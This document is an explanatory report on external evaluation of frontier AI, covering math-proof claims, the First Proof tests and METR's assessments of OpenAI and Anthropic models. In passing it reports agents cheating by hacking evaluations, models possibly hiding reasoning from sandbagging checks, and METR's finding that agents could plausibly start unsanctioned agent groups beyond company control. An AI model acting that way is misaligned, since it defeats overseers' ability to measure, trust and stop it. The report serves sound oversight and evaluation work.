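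The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved it in November with a non-public Anthropic model, on the third day of a run. This shows that people outside Anthropic can also get such results from its internal models. But the startup used its own research system, so the proof is evidence of what the model and that system can do together.

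Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a prediction in number theory, with a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. A good choice of approach can save months of work, so any judgment of what the agents could do alone depends heavily on how much his guidance helped.

Anthropic gave its model the most credit. In December it released a five-page paper, with Claude listed as author, on the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. The paper is short enough for experts to study easily, but its length doesn't show how long the search took or how many other arguments failed.

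### The missing denominator

Suppose a company announces that its internal model has solved three open problems. The model's success rate is 15% if the company tried it on 20 problems and 0.06% if it tried 5,000. The three published proofs could be the same in both cases, but a mathematician with a similar problem would have good reason to try the model in the first case and little reason to expect anything from it in the second. Even with 20 problems, the 15% is only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%.

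The cost per solution differs just as much. If each problem costs $350 to try, the company that tried 20 problems spent $7,000, or about $2,300 per solution, and the company that tried 5,000 spent $1.75 million, or about $580,000 per solution.

The number of attempts at each problem also matters. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. If Lean can identify a correct proof automatically, a company with enough money can get a valid result from a model that nearly always fails. The result is still true and the ability is real, but a user who can afford only a few attempts won't benefit much. Without an automatic check, someone would also have to find the correct proof among hundreds of wrong ones.

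A meaningful success rate requires a list of problems fixed before the test and a result for every problem on it. The number of problems alone is not enough, because the company may have chosen them to suit the model. A list of 20 could contain only problems that looked nearly solved, while a list of 5,000 could include some that experts have failed to solve for decades. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark for computer-checked mathematics, gives the average over ten independent runs per problem. It also compares two amounts of computing, one 16 times the other, so readers can see how much extra computing raises the score.

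### First Proof

*First Proof* is a test of this kind for research mathematics. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but had never made them public, and they kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged at least five of the proofs very likely correct. It had first thought its proof of the second problem was probably correct too, but changed its mind after the organisers published their comments and other mathematicians examined the proof. A proof in ordinary language can convince a company's own experts and still be wrong, so such proofs need outside referees more than Lean proofs do.

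The number of questions was known, but the total of five solved problems does not describe a single version of the model. OpenAI was still training it, and it solved two problems at first and at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it for clearer proofs after hearing from experts. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

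Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that OpenAI and Google had at least partly solved eight problems, compared with three for the public. Stronger unreleased models might explain the gap, but so might better internal software or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said its system had worked with no human intervention.

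The organisers made the second batch much stricter and ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten new problems to four AI systems and allowed no human help during the runs. Thirty mathematicians were available to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed at most minor revisions. The referees often found that the systems had explained routine steps carefully but skimmed over the hardest ones.

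The organisers also published costs, which show how much a score can depend on the budget. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system built on public models that solved six of the ten problems at about $350 per problem attempted, or $580 per problem solved. GPT-5.5 Pro, given one query per problem, solved four of nine at about $12 per query, or $27 per problem solved. The systems might do better on typical research questions of this length, because the organisers had checked beforehand that several other public models could not solve any of the ten.

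Internal models could not take part in the second batch because the organisers accepted only systems based on publicly available models. They also insisted on publishing the code and logs. The February results therefore remain the better guide to what internal models could do on First Proof, although that test was less strict. OpenAI's internal model solved about five problems in February and the best public system solved six in June, which suggests that public systems were at most a few months behind. The comparison is rough because the problems were different and OpenAI's staff had helped its model.

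The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026 and expected to use a similar process.

### Famous problems as a yardstick

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter objecting to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They criticised the companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verifying results, giving proper credit and passing on mathematical knowledge, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*.

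Tao had explained in August why the number of solved problems might stop working as a proxy for progress. It was a reasonable measure in the past because people who solved a hard problem usually also developed new techniques and trained students along the way. The number becomes less informative once companies aim directly at it.

The Navier–Stokes result is a poor guide to how much the same model would help with ordinary work. OpenAI could justify spending millions of dollars on the problem because it was famous, but few other research questions would get 10,000 agents.

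OpenAI argues that new research is perhaps the most important test of advanced models, because benchmarks can miss skills such as sustaining a long chain of reasoning. Solutions to famous open problems are also hard to fake. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. A company could secretly hire experts to prove an obscure result and credit its model, but it could hardly do the same with a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years.

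Smaller contributions, such as a hint about which method to try, are easier to hide. The prompts and logs would help outsiders look for them, and First Proof released the logs for its second batch. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its Navier–Stokes prompts. The prompts would show what its staff told the agents, but not which ideas the agents developed in the 2.7 million messages they sent.

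## METR's tests and reviews from outside the company

A company chooses which of its model's proofs to publish, but an outside evaluator with access to the model can set its own tasks and count failures as well as successes. METR has tested unreleased models this way for several companies. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens.

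METR has access to a model for only a short time before its release, so it also relies on information from the company. This information became more important during 2026, as the best models began to pass METR's hardest tasks.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. This estimate would be too low if OpenAI had a tool or prompting method that METR had never seen, or had suppressed one of the model's abilities. Testing can't easily rule out either possibility, so METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR reported that the answers made it more confident in its measurements.

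METR put a similar checklist to Anthropic soon afterwards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the questions but not the answers, which METR could not publish. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability;
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best seen inside the company;
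- the model had no abilities that depended on tools or settings METR lacked.

Anthropic had to correct one of its answers on the checklist. It first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide things in that reasoning, which METR reads to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming on capability tests. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

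OpenAI gave a similar set of assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR published a summary of them and stated that it had assumed they were true without verifying them. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text.

METR estimated this model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then projected how far OpenAI's models might get by April 2026. Its worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, which allowed for OpenAI having already used similarly capable models internally before the release. METR's March estimate for Anthropic's early Mythos Preview was already higher, at least 16 hours. That estimate was very uncertain and doesn't refute a forecast that covered only OpenAI, but it shows the risk of using one company's past progress to set a ceiling for the whole industry. METR had warned that an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend, and the probable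 jump in model size with Mythos Preview may have done so.

### Mythos 5 and the missing upper bound

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound quickly. The model generally did better than the early snapshot of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise.

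METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, but it could not establish an upper bound from these tasks, so the results could also fit a larger advance. Its case against a larger advance rested partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, which suggested that progress was on trend.

The comparison with Mythos Preview also set a fairly low bar, because the early snapshot seemed notably weaker than the April version, as Barry noted in an online comment. Mythos 5 could have beaten that snapshot without being much better than the version Anthropic's partners were using.

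Epoch AI's score for Fable 5 was close to the industry trend, which supports METR's judgement reasonably well. METR also thought Mythos 5 probably could not carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably by itself, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

### What an upper bound costs

For an upper bound, testers need tasks that the model fails, and they have to show that it failed for lack of ability.

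METR checked its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in several ways. It allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own coding scaffold, which seemed to perform worse than METR's. After reviewing failed runs by an earlier snapshot, METR identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The estimate was 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted runs in which the model had cheated as successes. All these estimates were within the original interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

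METR then examined how long a horizon its tasks could measure. It combined the best performance by any model on each task into the results of one imaginary model, which had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. Picking the luckiest model on each task inflates these numbers, so no real model was near that level in November 2025, though the early Mythos Preview reached about that level four months later.

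Measuring beyond that point requires longer tasks. By one published estimate, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

The new tasks might not be useful for long. If the chance of success is h/(h + t), as in the earlier example, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass a third of the 32-hour tasks. After two doublings of its horizon, it should pass two-thirds, and the tasks would no longer provide much of an upper bound. Two doublings would take about 14 months at the 2019–2025 rate, or eight months at the faster rate that METR has also measured. METR would spend part of that time building and timing the tasks.

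Another option is a task with no maximum score. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. METR's example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

Suppose an agent's first 1% gain costs $1,000 in tokens and computing, its second $2,000 and its third $5,000. Two gains cost $3,000 with the agent and $5,000 with people, but three cost $8,000 with the agent and $7,500 with people. The cost curves cross at about $7,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A stronger agent would have a higher horizon, and the measure can keep rising as long as the competition leaves room for improvement. However, it covers only one kind of work, and a company could train a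 model to be good at that work.

### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

METR used a constrained version of the speedrun in its next tests of Anthropic's models. By then, Anthropic was also giving METR much more information.

| Model | METR's summary | What METR tested | What Anthropic supplied | Anthropic's control of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 38 software tasks and one research task | A small amount of information on capabilities | No terms stated |
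| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Speedrun, research report, judging arguments | 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire, staff interview | Could review and edit |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Speedrun and other work through the API | Questionnaire, researcher interview, other information | Could review and edit |

METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models. It supplemented these sources with its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. The 212 scores covered far more than METR could have tested in that time.

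An evaluator can check a list like this by rerunning some of the tests. If it picked 10 of the 212 scores at random and reproduced them all, it could be 95% confident only that less than about a quarter of the full list was wrong. If it reproduced all of a random 30, that limit would be about 9%. But the evaluator would still not know whether the company had left out benchmarks on which the model did badly.

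In METR's own tests, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on the speedrun than Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, according to the findings Anthropic published in the model's system card. It was still below expert level at writing an open-ended research report and judging conceptual arguments, the two tests that required the most judgement. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression.

METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than the public models of the time. It thought the speedrun result was consistent with above-trend progress in specific skills useful for AI research, but found it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for similar tasks. If so, the result would be weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar research problems.

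Anthropic's own measures in the same document suggested a smaller gain. On the AECI, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, differences well within the error bars. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line, and that progress had since continued at about the old pace.

On another internal test, CoBench, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5. CoBench gives a model Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for such work, and the company suggested that the model had stopped investigating too soon during the test. Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5, about level with it or slightly behind, depending on the test. The speedrun alone would have made progress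 look much faster than the other measures did.

METR also used a source of information that it could not disclose to become more confident about the model's upper bound. METR's tasks are weakest at measuring upper bounds, so this source may have mattered a good deal. Readers can't assess the source or tell how much weight METR gave it, so they have to trust METR's judgement on this point.

On 22 September, METR (2026) published a similar assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, based on five tasks and another ten business days of access. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 are dated the next day, but METR (2026) published them 47 days later, on 9 November. METR believed, based mainly on the speedrun, the questionnaire and the interview, that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a model can easily check whether its work succeeded. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could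 not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

METR measured the speedrun result itself, while the questionnaire and interview are Anthropic's account of its own model. All of this evidence agreed, but the sources may share a bias. If Anthropic had trained the model on tasks similar to the speedrun, for example, the result could look impressive and staff could honestly report large gains on that kind of work, even if the model's judgement on less well-defined problems had improved much less.

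The delay also made the observations less timely. The industry trend rises by 14 ECI points a year, or about 1.8 points in 47 days. METR had tested an early snapshot of the model and had since published a newer assessment based on much more internal information. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's public counterpart on the day METR's summary appeared, so outsiders could begin checking METR's judgement immediately.

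Anthropic's right to edit is a separate problem. For both Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR therefore stands behind the published wording, but readers of the final version can't tell whether an earlier draft was more critical or contained a finding that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

The terms had been narrower for METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. METR understood that Anthropic would check the text for confidential information but not approve the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. Publishing a list of edits, with confidential details removed, would help readers judge the later summaries.

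### The February 2026 risk report

METR can also assess a company's argument without running a new test. In May 2026, it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument depended largely on showing that the models weren't capable enough.

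Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Even a unanimous small survey can't rule out much. At the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said it could not. If those 16 were a random sample who answered independently, up to about 17% of the company's researchers could still have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence. With 15 negative answers and one missing, the limit would be about 18%. Miscounting one answer would therefore hardly change the statistical result, but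 it is a reason to check the rest of the report carefully.

People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet thought the tools had made them faster. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would overrate the model, which would make their view that it could not replace a researcher more convincing. But employees may have reasons to play down a risk that could delay a release, and a survey alone can't establish which bias is stronger.

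METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, although AI could speed up research substantially long before that point. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, as well as other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the original report had not provided adequate evidence for it. Based on the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 went on sale, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

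Three months of public use had supplied the missing evidence. Suppose the public would have an 80% chance of noticing within three months that a model could automate a field. An absence of reports would then be five times as likely if the model lacked that ability as if it had it. For an internal model, outsiders might have only a 5% chance of hearing about the ability. The absence of reports would then be just 1.05 times as likely if the model lacked it, which is almost no evidence.

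METR could still evaluate an internal model if the company let it, but thousands of customers would not be trying the model on their own problems. A restricted release falls between an internal model and a public one. Mythos Preview's partners, for example, used the model for defensive security work, which provided little evidence about its ability to do other research. For a model kept inside the company, Anthropic would have needed to provide the missing evidence itself.

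METR published two versions of this review. One covered the report as Anthropic originally sent it, and the other accounted for changes METR expected in an updated public version. METR recommended that readers use the original. Readers can compare the two to see how the expected changes affected METR's assessment, which they can't do with the edited summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

### The Frontier Risk Report

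In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time instead of waiting for each to release a model. In February and March, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings without naming the models.

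METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also drew on information from the companies, public reports of what AI had done, and cases where expected evidence was missing.

METR found that AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside these companies. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as finding vulnerabilities, making code run faster and rebuilding existing programs. The MirrorCode benchmark requires agents to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they could complete tasks in it that would take people weeks.

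The models were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, avoiding detection and anticipating an opponent's moves. METR later found a similar gap between well-defined and open-ended tasks when it tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A single figure for the length of task a model can do would not show this difference.

METR also found that agents had cheated in some of the long runs that appeared to succeed, for instance by hacking the evaluation. Testers who didn't look for cheating would overestimate how much work the models could do.

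In the report, METR also judged that agents using these internal models could plausibly have started a small group of AI agents running without the company's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large group from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR said its depth of access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It expected that within months, as capabilities improved, such groups would become harder to stop.

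Because this approach did not tie tests to a release, METR could examine the strongest models a company had at the time, even if they never went on sale, and a company could not avoid scrutiny simply by delaying a launch. METR considers regular assessments of this kind more promising than reports on single models, and carried out a second exercise from August to October.

The findings still took about two months to reach the public, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the meantime. METR's summary also gives one set of conclusions for all four companies. Readers can learn roughly what the strongest internal models could do in early 2026, but not which company was ahead or how much more capable its internal models were than its public ones.

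## METR inside Anthropic: an assessment with most of the key evidence redacted

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had staff working at Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI itself contributed to any change. Answering this requires a record of many models, including some that never went on sale, and some knowledge of how the company does its research, so testing one model before its release isn't enough. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

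### What METR saw

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly six months of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of the evidence, which also includes measurements from several stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

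METR did not test the unreleased models, and it neither requested nor received access to do so, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). For Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, METR had run at least a few tasks of its own, so it could compare Anthropic's account with those results. In this assessment it saw far more of the company's records, but the benchmark scores in them were Anthropic's.

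METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could estimate the acceleration without this check, but the check might have helped to explain it, because a company can also speed up progress without any help from AI by moving computing power into capabilities research.

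METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. As usual, METR took no payment, and it used its free tokens mostly to analyse data. Its dependence on Anthropic for future access is harder to fix. METR noted that criticising the redactions could affect what companies let it see later.

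The terms were better in one respect than those for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which let Anthropic review and edit METR's text. This time METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could also tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the assessment came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like evidence of rapid progress. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and a finding that his company had sped up was awkward for him, so it is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic better.

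### From benchmark scores to a factor of two

AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is now than in an earlier reference period. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as that period. Its main measurement was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the reference period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Scores since October 2025 |
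| Alternative AECI analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Other analysis choices |
| AECI with all developers' models | 1.4 | Rivals' models included |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Benchmarks, interviews and redacted evidence |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in the past year as it previously made in nearly two. The figure is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic published in April, in its chart for Mythos Preview, with the break in the trend placed at Claude Opus 4.5. That chart had very few models after the break. METR's version includes later models, some of them unreleased, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. On 1 September, Anthropic had still favoured the one-time jump.

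The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models. It also depends on one assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Such an assumption can change the ratio because it sets how much ability each point on the scale represents. If a point above the October 2025 level represents only 80% as much ability as a point below it, the recent gains shrink by a fifth and the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, even though no model's answers have changed. Anthropic's internal benchmarks are increasingly saturated, as METR noted, which makes it harder to determine how much ability each point represents.

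METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models were included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' models distorts the comparison.

The AECI results alone could support almost any estimate from a barely noticeable acceleration to a near tripling. METR settled on a factor of about 2 because it had other evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes this evidence as wide-ranging support for the acceleration, nearly all of it redacted. Most of the team, but not all, accepted METR's estimate.

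The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", in which someone can state clearly what the model should do and grade the result. METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to broader work. Progress may be slower on work that needs more judgement, as METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 had suggested.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain.

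The 80% can mean slightly different things. If the causes add, a pace of 2 is 1.0 above the old pace and AI supplies 0.8 of that, so AI alone would bring progress to 1.8 times the old pace. If they multiply, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the factor for everything else is 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The uncertainty in the overall pace matters much more than this choice. At the same 80%, multiplying gives an AI factor of about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3.

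METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the cause. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, which Anthropic redacted.

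One researcher said in an interview that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff never ran some experiments, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

Staff also answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a survey that METR published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may be working quickly on tasks they would not have bothered to do before.

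Even so, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2 to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, set out the reasoning. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose better methods supplied a share s of the old rate of progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, the rate at which methods improve has to rise by a factor k such that

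(1 − s) + s·k = 2, which gives k = 1 + 1/s.

With s at two-thirds, k is 2.5, and with s at one-half it is 3. This matches Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not supply more of it. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Raising output by a factor of k therefore takes k² times as much labour, or about 6 to 9 times. As researchers use up the easier ideas, keeping the faster pace takes more and more help from AI, so Cotra guessed that the gain in labour today would need to be about tenfold. That is close to the result of the Slack poll, but Cotra's figure is very uncertain and the poll is weak evidence.

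Anthropic's calculation in April implied that a productivity gain of about 40-fold was needed, far more than 12-fold. If the October poll is roughly right, either experiments limit research less than Anthropic assumed, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

In July, METR's Kwa (2026) had started from a different measure, the amount of code merged at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was worth as much as before, and on that assumption coding agents more than doubled researchers' output in every economic model in the analysis. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. By Cotra's reasoning, a gain only just above a factor of 2 would not come close to doubling the pace of progress.

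### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Outsiders can still check part of the benchmark trend, though they cannot rerun the internal benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index covers Anthropic's released models, and METR's graph gives scores for several unreleased ones. The reader dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw that graph with other trend lines. In one version, which allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. In another, which assumed that the model took ten weeks to affect research, it was 1.69 times the earlier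 one. Both ratios are lower than METR's 1.9 but inside its interval, so a one-time jump does not seem to explain the whole increase in slope.

Readers can check much less about the cause. They have METR's 80% figure and selected quotations from staff, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main factor. METR gave no figures for individual stages of training and no forecasts for future models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of which bottlenecks it considered and how close they are.

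Outsiders might not be able to settle the matter even if they could read the redacted evidence. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Readers are therefore relying on METR's judgement of ambiguous data, which is riskier than relying on its report of a clear measurement. METR said this reliance was "much more than would be ideal".

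Anthropic had made the general case for this arrangement three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

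Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

That reason is credible, because if Anthropic has found methods that nearly double its pace, a description of them would be very useful to its rivals. But the reason applies most strongly to the evidence about causes, where outside scrutiny would help most. Outsiders can't judge whether the redacted non-AI factor is a minor influence or a serious alternative to METR's explanation unless they know what it is.

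### The August risk report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which described the same acceleration less fully. Anthropic published the report two days after METR's work began. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it covered the period to 15 July and disclosed Model 2, an internal model that the company had no plans to release. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

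METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

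The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had said which way it expected to be wrong. But readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, and no available method can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public version sounded more certain than the private one because it left out the possibility that the company had already passed 2.

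Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of 2 to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase is due to AI automating that research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

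METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When METR (2026) assessed risk in its review of the February report, it could cite three months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6. Model 2 had no public users, so METR had to rely more on non-public data.

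Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two positions are close, and both are compatible with the policy's wording. METR compared the present pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, the same present pace would be less than twice that baseline.

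### How the estimate could be wrong

METR said the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the evidence shows. It could be lower if non-AI factors mattered more than METR thought, or if Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly during the reference period. On the redrawn graph, AECI scores now rise by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the normal rate was 18, the ratio would be 1.6.

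The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist developed this possibility into the most substantial public objection, in a late entry to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic's doubling could therefore be the effect of large-scale training for reasoning, which it adopted after OpenAI did. Nobody attributes OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, which were not good enough in 2024.

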